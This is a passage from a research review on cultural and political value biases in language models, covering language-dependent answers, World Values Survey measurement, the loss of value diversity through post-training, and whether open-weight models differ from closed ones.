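Guey and colleagues also tested whether Wikipedia could explain the language advantage. They measured the size of each candidate's article in each of the 12 languages. In this version of the analysis, allowing for article size lowered the odds ratio for a matching language only from 1.59 to 1.50. If models named Popov more in Russian because the Russian edition had more text about him, this adjustment should have removed much of the advantage.

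This is evidence against the simplest link between Wikipedia and the answers. It doesn't rule out a link, because an article's size doesn't show whom it credits or how many times a developer repeated it in training. The advantage was also larger for people whose countries honour them in ways such as holidays, stamps and statues. But Korea's Choe Yun-ui gained 11 points in Korean with no such honours. Textbooks, newspapers and websites in each language may matter more than any single source.

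In a smaller study, *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) found similar differences on more political questions. They asked 13 models about 14 disputed statements in four languages. On whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918, the answers in Hungarian departed most from the general consensus. When the researchers asked a question four times in the same language, the models gave the same yes or no every time in only 75% to 81% of cases, so some of the differences between languages are probably due to chance.

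### Local knowledge behind weaker language skills

If people write about a culture mostly in its own language, models might answer questions about the culture better in that language. But models are usually more capable in English, which could hide the benefit. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects by testing about 80 models in 13 languages.

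They used two kinds of multiple-choice question: some about a particular culture, and some that needed no local knowledge. The models answered both kinds in English and in the local language. A statistical method converted the results into ability scores that allowed for the difficulty of each question. The researchers then calculated

knowledge advantage = (local score − English score on cultural questions) − (local score − English score on general questions)

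For Telugu and Nepali, the average gap was −0.27 on cultural questions and −1.22 on general ones, so the knowledge advantage was −0.27 − (−1.22), or 0.95. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, these gaps mean that its chance in Telugu or Nepali would be about 43% for a cultural question and 23% for a general one.

The knowledge advantage was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. For Chinese and French, models did better outright on cultural questions in the local language than in English. This fits Miquel-Ribé's finding that much local material never reaches the English edition.

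Translation is another possible explanation. The general questions were translated from English, while the cultural ones were written in the local language and translated into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it would lower the local-language score on general questions and the English score on cultural ones, creating the appearance of a knowledge advantage where none exists. Native speakers checked the translations of the cultural questions, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Models may also have trained on some of the local exams that supplied the questions.

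For now, a Telugu speaker may be more likely to get a correct answer about Telugu culture by asking in English. Improving a model's Telugu could help more than teaching it new facts.

### When retrieved sources disagree

The pages a model retrieves may contradict each other. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested which account models repeat. They inserted invented facts into real news articles so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. For example, an English article might name John Delcroft as the original singer of a fictional band, while a Chinese article named John Ashwren. They asked who the singer was, then swapped the languages of the two articles and asked again. A model that answered "Ashwren" the first time and "Delcroft" the second had followed the Chinese article both times.

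The researchers tested 12 models with articles in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The models nearly always gave one name without mentioning the other. With the longest collections of articles, about 25,000 words, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 2,385 of 2,400 cases. The researchers had told the models to give only a name, which discouraged them from mentioning the conflict. But when the researchers removed that instruction from some of the tests, the models still didn't mention most conflicts.

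Language decided the answer in at most about a tenth of cases. In those cases, models from both China and the West tended not to choose the Russian article, and several favoured the language of the question. With the longest collections, the models also tended to favour Chinese. The amount of training data can't easily explain these preferences, since the models often chose Turkish over English. Most of the models were small and had little or no time to reason before answering, so a larger model that reasons at length might detect more conflicts.

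These results seem to contradict those of Guey and colleagues, whose models acknowledged a dispute in 95% of answers. The results probably differ because people have written a great deal about who invented the radio, much of it describing the question as disputed, while nobody has written about a dispute over the fictional singer. Two Wikipedia editions that give different casualty figures for the same battle, without mentioning each other, are more like the case of the singer. A chatbot that retrieved both might report one figure as fact.

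Retrieval can also make a model's answers differ more between languages, as *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found when models retrieved articles from state media aimed at foreigners.

### How to isolate Wikipedia's effect

Most of these studies can't separate Wikipedia's influence from that of other text in the same language. A model that names Popov in Russian may have learned about him from Russian Wikipedia, a school textbook or a newspaper article about Radio Day. The training experiments in the quality audit by Tatariya and colleagues did change the Wikipedia text, but they measured language skills, not viewpoints.

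A better experiment would train several copies of one model in exactly the same way, except for the text:

- the full collection
- the collection without Russian Wikipedia
- the collection without an equal amount of other Russian text
- the collection with Russian Wikipedia replaced by a Russian translation of the English edition

If removing Russian Wikipedia reduced mentions of Popov more than removing the same amount of other Russian text, the encyclopedia would have an influence beyond its size. The last version would show whether the encyclopedia's viewpoint mattered, since the model would still be trained on an encyclopedia in Russian. The researchers would also need to remove copies of the articles from other websites and repeat the training several times to rule out chance, which would be expensive with a large model.

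Waight and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Chinese news. They further trained copies of Llama 2, whose original training data included relatively little Chinese, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web text. They then gave every copy the same post-training in English and asked it about China's leaders and institutions.

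All three sets made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. With 64,000 documents, the copy trained on web text still described China as an autocracy when asked in Chinese, while the copy trained on scripted news described it as a democracy. The shift was largest in Chinese but also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

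Because all three sets were in Chinese, language alone can't explain the difference in their effects. This is the best evidence so far that a particular source's viewpoint can change a model's answers. But the experiment added the articles at the end of pretraining, where they may influence the model more than if developers had mixed them in with trillions of other words. It also tested news that followed a government script. Wikipedia's editors rarely repeat one message so consistently, so a typical edition may have a much weaker effect.

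Developers also cannot assume that text in a country's language will carry its government's viewpoint. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four regional adaptations of Google's Gemma model with the original, using questions based on Russian disinformation. It found a "less predictable relationship" than expected between the models' answers, the language of the question and the origin of the training text. One suggested reason is that the training text for Saiga, the Russian adaptation, probably included journalism and scholarship by people who dispute the official story.

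## Whose values do language models express, and how is this measured?

Training on scripted news can make a model describe China as a democracy, but an opinion of one government is only a small part of a person's values. To find out whose values a model's answers resemble overall, researchers usually give it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered.

### The World Values Survey and its map

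Most of these studies use the World Values Survey (WVS), which asks people about religion, politics, gender equality and trust in strangers, among other topics. The Policy Institute at King's reports in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* that more than 450,000 people have taken part since 1981. The survey's seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Combined with a European survey that shares many of its questions, this wave covers 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The WVS began an eighth wave in 2024, but studies of language models still mostly rely on the seventh, so they compare new models with opinions that are several years old.

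The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the survey's measures to map the world's cultures. The measures, listed in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), include happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, national pride, the importance of God, and views on whether abortion and homosexuality can be justified.

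The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. Traditional societies put more weight on religion, family and authority, while secular ones more readily accept divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values include tolerance, gender equality and protecting the environment.

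To calculate the positions, researchers turn each person's answers into numbers. A statistical method then finds the two combinations of questions that account for most of the differences between people. Each person gets a score on both, and a country's position is the average of its people's scores. A model's answers can go through the same formula, which gives

distance = √[(model's x − country's x)² + (model's y − country's y)²]

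Inglehart and Welzel calculate that the two axes account for more than 70% of the differences between countries on these measures. Greco and colleagues find that the axes account for only 39% of the differences between individuals. The map therefore describes differences between countries, such as Jordan and Finland, better than differences between two people in the same country.

### Default values and values on request

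The simplest way to place a model on the map is to have it choose answers to the ten questions. Tao, Viberg and colleagues tested OpenAI's models this way in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), and later added GPT-4o (May 2024). They asked the questions in English, told each model to respond as "an average human being", and averaged the results over several wordings of that instruction. All five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, most resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

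They then told the models to answer as somebody born and living in a particular country, for 107 countries and territories in turn. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer to 71% of the places. But the results for individual places varied enormously:

| Place | GPT-4o's distance by default | Distance when told the place |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
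| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

GPT-4o could represent Jordanian values quite accurately when asked to, but it didn't express them by default. Its default answers were close to those of Finns, yet it did badly when asked to answer as a Finn, perhaps because it exaggerated Finnish stereotypes.

The difference matters because people seldom state their nationality before asking for advice. Someone in Amman who doesn't mention Jordan gets the model's default values, even if the model could have represented Jordanian values well. A developer could add the user's country to every request, but for about three in ten places, that would have left GPT-4o's match with local values unchanged or made it worse.

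These models are old now, but newer ones express similar values by default. When Greco and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B without a persona, its answers placed it in the secular, self-expression corner of the map. They then had it answer as 93,312 fictional people, whose positions covered a much wider area than the world's countries do. The descriptions of these people already included their religiosity, happiness and national pride, which the ten questions also ask about, so the wide spread is less impressive than it sounds.

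Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, prompted five open-weight models with occupations instead of nationalities. The models' answers were more secular when they were prompted as auditors and more traditional when they were prompted as people in religious occupations. But the answers for most of the 234 occupations stayed in a Western-leaning part of the map, so a model prompted as an accountant seems to answer as a Western accountant unless the user specifies otherwise.

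### The probability of each answer

A model's answer doesn't show how close the choice was. If a model always picks the most likely option, it will answer "agree" whether it gives that option a probability of 51% or 99%. Researchers can instead compare the model's probabilities with the shares of people who gave each answer, though these probabilities aren't available for many closed models.

Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used this method with surveys by the Pew Research Center in 12 Asian countries and territories. Their main score is

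representativeness = 1 − distance between the two sets of shares ÷ (number of answers − 1)

The distance measures how far along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match people's. In an invented example, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and a model gives those answers probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%. The cumulative shares for the first three answers are 40%, 70% and 90% for people and 70%, 90% and 98% for the model. The gaps of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.08 add up to 0.58. Dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.19, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 81%. A program that gave every answer 25% regardless of the question would score 83%.

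Scores around 90% are therefore less reassuring than they look. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini scored 95.2% for representativeness on questions that didn't mention religion and 90.2% on those that did, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. Shankar and colleagues conclude that models consistently misrepresent religious opinion, but their other results support this less clearly. On two alternative measures of distance, Gemini matched people slightly better on the religious questions than on the others. GPT-4o-Mini's representativeness was even lower, at 88.8%, on questions about subjects such as age, income and education.

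A separate test in the same audit had a more worrying result. Given a favourable and an unfavourable scenario about a religious group in India, GPT-4o-Mini tended to pick the unfavourable one as more plausible for Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis, and the favourable one for Hindus and Sikhs. A model could match average opinion in India fairly well and still do this, since Hindus make up most of the population.

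Asking in the local language brought the model's answers closer to people's, at least by one measure. For Google's Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala reduced this divergence from 0.47 to 0.32, where 0 means identical. A second measure changed little, from 0.49 to 0.47.

### Values in free text

Few people ask a chatbot to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. They are more likely to ask whether to marry the person their parents have chosen. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave ten such dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on behalf of users from ten countries. Some prompts were in the user's language, some stated the country ("I am from India"), and some did both. Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The audit then calculated

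gap = rating of the advice − score for the country's survey answers on a related question

For example, India's answers on gender roles convert to 2.08. If a model's advice to an Indian woman about working after marriage had a rating of 3.9, the gap would be +1.82, meaning the advice was more individualist than Indian opinion.

The average gap was +0.76. It was largest for Nigeria (+1.85), followed by India (+0.82), while Germany's was +0.68. By topic, the gap was largest for women's careers after marriage (also +1.85). The models became slightly more deferential than the surveys would predict (−0.26) when users asked whether to challenge a manager. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) had nearly the same average gap, and Gemini's was about half as large (+0.46).

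The language of the question had no consistent effect. When users stated their country, switching from English to their own language made Claude's advice a little more collectivist and Gemini's a little more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly.

Japan was the only country with a negative gap, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to old stereotypes of Japan as a group-oriented society. But Japan scored higher on individualism in the survey than the United States (4.07 versus 3.52), largely because Japanese respondents accept divorce and aren't very religious. The scale may be measuring secularism as much as individualism, so the gap could come partly from a stereotype in the models and partly from the scale.

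The size of the other gaps is also uncertain. Advice ratings and converted survey answers both run from 1 to 5, but they aren't in the same unit, and the two models that rated the advice agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58). People who ask a chatbot about an arranged marriage are also more likely than their neighbours to have doubts about it, so an adviser who listened carefully might lean towards autonomy even in a very traditional country. The contrast between family and workplace advice is more informative, because the same models gave both kinds of advice and the same raters scored them.

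### Why alignment isn't diversity

All of these studies measure cultural alignment, but a model can improve its alignment without showing more value diversity. Suppose that people in country A answer a question 80/20 (80% agree and 20% disagree), and people in country B answer it 20/80. A model that answers 50/50 for both is 30 points from each, which may seem tolerable, yet it shows no difference where people differ by 60 points. Two other models help to show the problem:

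| Model's answers for A and B | Distance from each country | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 30 points | 0 points |
| 100/0 and 0/100 | 20 points | 100 points |
| 80/20 and 20/80 | 0 points | 60 points |

The model in the second row is better aligned with both countries than the one in the first, but it represents each country as unanimous when opinion in both is divided. Diversity therefore has to cover the range of opinion within each country as well as the differences between countries.

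Some common tests reward the 100/0 model. Researchers often have a model play individual respondents and count how many of their answers it gets right. If 80% of people in country A agree with a statement, a model that answers "agree" for everyone there is right 80% of the time. A model that answers "agree" for a random 80% of them is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A developer who trains for this kind of accuracy is, in effect, training the model to ignore minority opinions.

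Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found this kind of loss in six open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on WVS answers from 14 countries, then had them play other respondents, whose country, age, sex, education and social class the prompt described. They used two scores:

alignment = average similarity between the model's answers and the real respondents' answers

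diversity = average dissimilarity between the model's answers for respondents from different countries

Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but lowered diversity. The models' diversity scores ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 before fine-tuning, already below the 37.9 for real people, and all fell below 11 afterwards. In one extreme case, Google's Gemma 2 gained about 2 points of alignment while its diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so it gave almost the same answers whichever role it was given.

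The fine-tuned models had largely learned to give the most common answer. People's answers to each question were spread across 3.6 different options on average, while the models' answers covered little more than one. Sometimes the models settled on an unpopular answer. On a question about how often people attend religious services, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 mostly gave an answer that only 6% of people had chosen.

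The diversity score also has a flaw, because it mixes differences between countries with differences between individuals. In the example above, a model that answered 50/50 at random for both countries would give different answers for half of all pairs of respondents. It would score 50 despite treating the countries identically. But this flaw can't explain a fall to 0.5, because a score that low means both kinds of difference had almost disappeared.

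### Where in training values form

These models had already been through their developers' post-training, so some diversity may have disappeared earlier. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed one model from the start. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is available as it was after pretraining, and the Tulu 3 models, which other developers built from it, are available after each later stage. Ziaei had every version play WVS respondents from 12 countries and calculated

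spread = standard deviation of the model's answers ÷ standard deviation of people's answers

| Stage | Answers exactly right | Spread (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After the final stage | 50.6% | 0.60 |

The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, removed half the spread and added less than one point of accuracy. Later stages didn't bring the spread back. Some of what disappeared was probably noise, since the pretrained model varied more than people do. But it wasn't all noise, because that model's overall distributions of answers were closer to people's than those of any other model in the study.

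Ziaei then trained the preference-trained version further on WVS answers. It became the most accurate model in the study, at 57.9%, but its spread fell to 0.50. For Nigeria it kept only 11% of the human spread, compared with 70% to 87% for Western, rich and industrialised countries. Making the model choose its answers more randomly hardly helped. The test used only six questions. Always giving the most common answer to each would have been right 52.6% of the time, and no stage in the table reached that accuracy.

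Supervised fine-tuning also seems to determine many of a model's opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly asked four pretrained models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion during post-training. GPT-4o labelled each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed.

The models' stances shifted early in training, toward the stance most common in the example answers. When a small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, its probability of giving a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38 and had essentially peaked after 9% of the training. About 72% of the relevant WildChat replies were neutral. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises in which 67% of the relevant replies were supportive. People use both collections to teach models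 to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions.

Training on preference data usually changed the stances much less, though one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. In two popular datasets, the answers raters preferred took similar positions to the ones they rejected, and differed mostly in tone, length or style. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the preferred and rejected answers took opposite positions, one common method, direct preference optimisation, shifted the models' stances substantially. Preference data can evidently change a model's values, but only if the answers being compared express different values.

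Post-training can also exaggerate imbalances in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on survey questions that pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. They varied each group's share of the examples from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On questions covered in training, the models gave the larger group's answer more often than its share of the examples. For instance, if 70% of the examples gave the Democrats' answer, a model would typically give the Democrats' answer to more than 70% of the questions. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration.

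A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples could undo a model's preference for one group, but direct preference optimisation on the same examples left most of it in place. Smaller models also picked up the preference when they were trained on a biased model's answers to tasks that contained no opinion questions. Liu and colleagues studied only American groups, but if the same happens with countries, a country that supplies 5% of the examples could have less than 5% of the influence.

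Pretraining still matters, since the state news that Waight and colleagues added to the pretraining data shaped the model's answers even after post-training. Pretraining probably gives a model a wide range of views it can express, and supervised fine-tuning makes a narrow part of that range its default.

### What questionnaires miss

Comparing a model with a country's average ignores disagreement within the country. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, using Re3Culture, a dataset they built with more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard values questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, and the four cultures differed by 0.354. A model that matched the Chinese average could therefore be nearly as far from older or rural Chinese people as from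 the Japanese.

The participants also answered twice, once for themselves and once as they thought their community expected. When language models played members of these communities, the models' answers were nearly always closer to the second set. The models may have learned what people say about their culture better than what its members privately think.

A second objection is that a model's answers can depend on how researchers ask. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, GPT-4 picked an option because of its place in the list up to 92% of the time. Another experiment covered 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. Such questionnaires often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I like meeting people" and "I avoid meeting people". People who agree with one usually disagree with the other, but models tended to agree with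 both, so a high score for sociability might mean only that the model tends to agree with statements.

A model that answers questionnaires consistently may still behave differently in conversation. In a study that Didenko and colleagues cite, the values models expressed in questionnaires barely correlated with those in their free-text replies (median correlation 0.04).

Re3Culture suggests that people's questionnaire answers, like those of language models, are a poor guide to how they rank values in specific situations. Participants filled in the questionnaire, then chose realistic dilemmas that mattered in their culture and ranked the values that should decide each one. Yao and colleagues used each person's questionnaire answers to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a dilemma. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

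One reason is that people's priorities change with the subject. Across the four cultures, participants put conformity above independence in questions of law and social justice, but put independence far ahead in decisions about their own lives. A model could reproduce a person's questionnaire answers perfectly and still give advice that the person would reject. Some of the error could have come from using a language model to match the values in the dilemmas to those in the questionnaire. The test also used a psychological questionnaire rather than the WVS, but the WVS asks mostly general questions too, so it probably has the same weakness.

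Looking only at people's final answers doesn't solve this, because two people can give the same answer for different reasons. A participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but the one in Singapore cared mainly about accuracy, while the one in China was more concerned with public safety and social order. They might well disagree about a true report that could cause a panic.

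People's preferences between chatbot replies are also a poor guide to their values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for preferring one reply in conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of those reasons mentioned values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. This may help explain why Bhatia and colleagues found that preference data changed models' stances so little.

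### Comparing models with each other

Didenko and colleagues built GYROval, a benchmark that deals with unstable answers by abandoning absolute scores. It has 224 short scenarios based on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, each with two defensible courses of action. The scenarios cover seven areas of life, such as family and work, and put the model in four roles: advising somebody, acting itself, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging what somebody else did. A model's score is the share of its choices at one end of an axis.

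The scores of 20 models shifted by more than 20% of the scale when the conditions changed, so a statement such as "this model is 70% secular" means little on its own. But the models' ranking stayed broadly the same across roles, areas of life and randomness settings. It was also broadly the same in Russian and English for the 11 models that took both versions. It is therefore more reasonable to say that one model is more secular than another, provided both answered the same scenarios.

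However, the models' ranking may have stayed stable because of the order of the options, which was the same every time. In 129 of the 141 cases where a program could identify the option that raised a model's score, it was the second one, so a model that simply preferred second options would rank high in every condition. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial effect of order in a pilot study, but they didn't keep its details, and they plan to repeat the test with the options reversed. No people have taken the test yet, so GYROval can rank models against each other but can't show which country's values any of them resembles.

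## Are open-weight models more diverse in their values than closed ones?

Comparing models with each other also tests LeCun's second claim, that open models will have diverse values. The evidence so far is mostly against it, at least for models as their developers release them. In English, open-weight and closed models express much the same values when they answer everyday requests. Models differ more on political questions, but the developer's country seems to affect those answers more than whether the weights are public.

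### What a fair test needs

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change them. If OpenAI released one of its closed models, a downloaded copy would give the same answers as the original, apart from any differences caused by hidden instructions or filters in OpenAI's service. If open-weight models as a group express different values from closed ones, the cause must be something else that tends to go with openness.

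Size could explain a difference in values between open and closed models, since many of the open-weight models that researchers test are small, while the closed ones are often flagship products. Release dates also differ, and values can change from one version of a model to the next. Country of origin is a third factor, because the best-known closed models are American and many popular open-weight ones are Chinese. Each developer also does its own post-training, which strongly influences a model's default values. A fair test would match open and closed models on all four factors. Outsiders can't fully do this, because developers of closed models seldom publish the models' size or post-training data. The nearest practical test would compare one company's open and closed models, such as Google's Gemma and Gemini.

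*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) put World Values Survey questions to two closed models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and three open ones, Llama 3, Qwen and BLOOM. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Both closed models came from one American company, OpenAI, while the open ones came from Meta, Alibaba and an international group of researchers who designed BLOOM to work in many languages. If the open models' answers varied more, that could be entirely because they had three developers instead of one, rather than because their weights were open.

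### Twenty-one models in one corner of the map

The largest comparison of default values is *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta. They collected 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with a fear of public speaking. For 70% of the requests, the possible replies differed along one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

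The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 requests and chose one of four replies to each. Two replies were at opposite ends of an axis, one was balanced, and one was Llama 3.3's default. A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival-oriented one 0. Each person's average scores determined their position on the map.

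Then 21 models answered the same requests in their own words. They included open models with up to 405 billion parameters and closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-4o scored each answer by comparing it with the balanced reply.

In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, while people's scores were spread across the whole map. To measure the difference, the researchers took the models' lowest score on each axis and counted a person as covered if they scored at or above that minimum on both axes. Only 41% of people were covered.

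Zhang and colleagues don't give separate averages for open and closed models, but their calculation shows that no open model gave clearly traditional and survival-oriented answers. The lowest scores set the boundary, so even one such model would have raised the 41% a great deal. The results are less useful for ranking the models within that corner, because GPT-4o agreed with human labels in 80% to 91% of cases and the researchers warn against reading much into small differences.

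The 41% may make the models look worse than they are. It leaves out every case in which somebody chose Llama's default reply, and people chose it often:

| Country | Share of choices that went to Llama's default reply |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Picking at random would give 25%. Many people, especially Americans, evidently liked the sort of answer models already give. Including these choices moved people's scores towards self-expression but left them evenly divided between traditional and secular.

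The five countries had very similar spreads of scores, and most of the disagreement was within each country. A French model and a Brazilian model that each matched their own country's average on requests like these would be almost the same, which weakens the case for one model per country.

Language made more difference. The models' answers varied slightly more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Asked in English to write an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the small model Llama 3.1 8B praised Wikipedia's inclusivity and its role in civic engagement. Asked in Hindi, it emphasized that Wikipedia is free, is checked for accuracy and saves time. But a small model also writes worse Hindi than English, which could account for some of the shift.

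### Similar answers from rival developers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended English requests to more than 70 open and closed models. They had each model answer every request 50 times, then compared embeddings of whole answers to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. The paper reports 25 of the models in detail.

The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For answers picked at random from the whole collection, it was between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, had an average similarity of 0.81 to those from OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and 0.82 to those from Qwen-Max, which Alibaba offered through its own service. On these requests, neither DeepSeek's openness nor its country of origin made its answers distinctive. When asked for a metaphor about time,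 the 25 models gave 1,250 answers that formed two main groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues don't know why the answers are so alike, but they suggest that developers may share sources of training data or train on text generated by other models. The second explanation would fit Bhatia and colleagues' finding that training on ChatGPT's replies quickly changes a model's stances. If developers in several countries train on ChatGPT's replies, their models could end up with the same stances, whether or not their weights are open.

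Similar text doesn't have to mean similar values, though. "You should obey your father" and "you shouldn't obey your father" differ by one word and would probably score as similar on a measure like this. There was also no human comparison, and fifty copywriters describing the same phone case, another of the requests, might repeat each other too.

### Playing people from five countries

Default answers are only half the question, since an open model might still be better at representing different cultures when somebody asks it to. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, tested 18 models this way. Each model played five people, from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey. For each pair of people, the researchers calculated

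difference = √(sum of squared gaps between their answers) ÷ √(sum of squared largest possible gaps)

If two people's answers to two questions on a four-point scale are one point apart on the first and two points apart on the second, the difference is √5 ÷ √18, or 0.53. A model's diversity score is the average difference over all ten pairs, multiplied by 100. The same calculation for the most common real answers in the five countries gives 44.1.

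No model reached that figure. The study included three models from each of six families:

| Family | Weights | Average diversity | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Closed | 34.0 | 32.6, 36.1 |
| Llama | Open | 30.6 | 23.6, 35.0 |
| Claude | Closed | 28.0 | 26.6, 28.9 |
| Grok | Closed | 27.7 | 25.2, 30.6 |
| GPT | Closed | 27.3 | 25.1, 31.4 |
| Qwen | Open | 25.0 | 20.4, 29.8 |

The six open models average 27.8 and the twelve closed ones 29.2. This gap is much smaller than the one between the two open families. The open-closed gap may not reflect the models' values at all, because the researchers ran the closed models with more randomness than Llama and Qwen, and random variation raises the score. In a separate check, chance alone produced scores of 7 to 15.

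Newer models weren't reliably more diverse. The newest Qwen model had the highest score in its family, but the newest Llama and GPT models had the lowest in theirs. Either open or closed models could therefore appear more diverse, depending on which versions the researchers picked.

LeCun proposes that people use many different models, so the more relevant test may be to run each of the five people on a different one. Xu and colleagues calculated scores for all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five roles. The most diverse combination scored only 1.65 points more than the best single model, still about six points below the human figure. Another combination scored 3.2 points more than a comparable single model and also matched the real answers slightly better.

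Mixing models helps a little, but even this gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the best of 1.89 million combinations will owe part of its score to luck. Two models can also differ for reasons unrelated to culture, such as a tendency to avoid extreme answers. Diversity fell by 1.3 points on average when models saw each other's answers before responding.

### Does the developer's country matter more?

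Political questions divide the models more clearly. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, using three wordings for each. Five concerned China: its treatment of minorities in general, Xinjiang, Tibet, its claims in the South China Sea, and its artificial islands there.

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Issues on which it supported China |
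|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | Open | 5 of 5 |
| Mistral-7B | France | Open | 2 of 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | Open | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | Closed | 1 of 5 |
| Four OpenAI models and Grok-3-mini | United States | Closed | 0 of 5 each |

The three open models cover the full range from 0 to 5, so openness predicts very little here. The developer's country predicts more, but with only one Chinese model, the effect of the country can't be separated from that of the company. Alali and colleagues also used DeepSeek through the company's own service, which may filter or adjust answers that a downloaded copy would not.

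DeepSeek did take the same side as the other eight models on 11 of the issues, including Russia's war in Ukraine and Greece's dispute with Turkey over the Aegean islands.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) used more models and a less direct method. It asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, choosing only people with Wikipedia summaries in all six. In a new conversation, it showed each model its own description and asked what the writer seemed to think of the person. It then averaged the ratings for figures who shared a position, such as support for the European Union or for nationalisation.

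The models differed mainly along a spectrum from progressive and pluralist to conservative and nationalist. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, and Google's Gemini were near the progressive end. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were at the conservative end. Of these four, only Gemini is closed. The open models thus included some of the most distinctive ones in the study, which is the best evidence for LeCun's claim. But the study had no closed model from an Arab country, so Jais and Silma may stand out because of where they come from rather than because they are open.

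Comparisons between models from the same country suggest the same. Among American models, Meta's open Llama resembled Google's closed Gemini, while Gemini and xAI's closed Grok were far apart. Among Chinese models, Baidu's closed model had a more local outlook than Alibaba's open Qwen. Baidu's was more favourable to figures who supported China and Russia, while Qwen was more favourable to those who supported the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was aiming at Chinese users and Alibaba at an international market.

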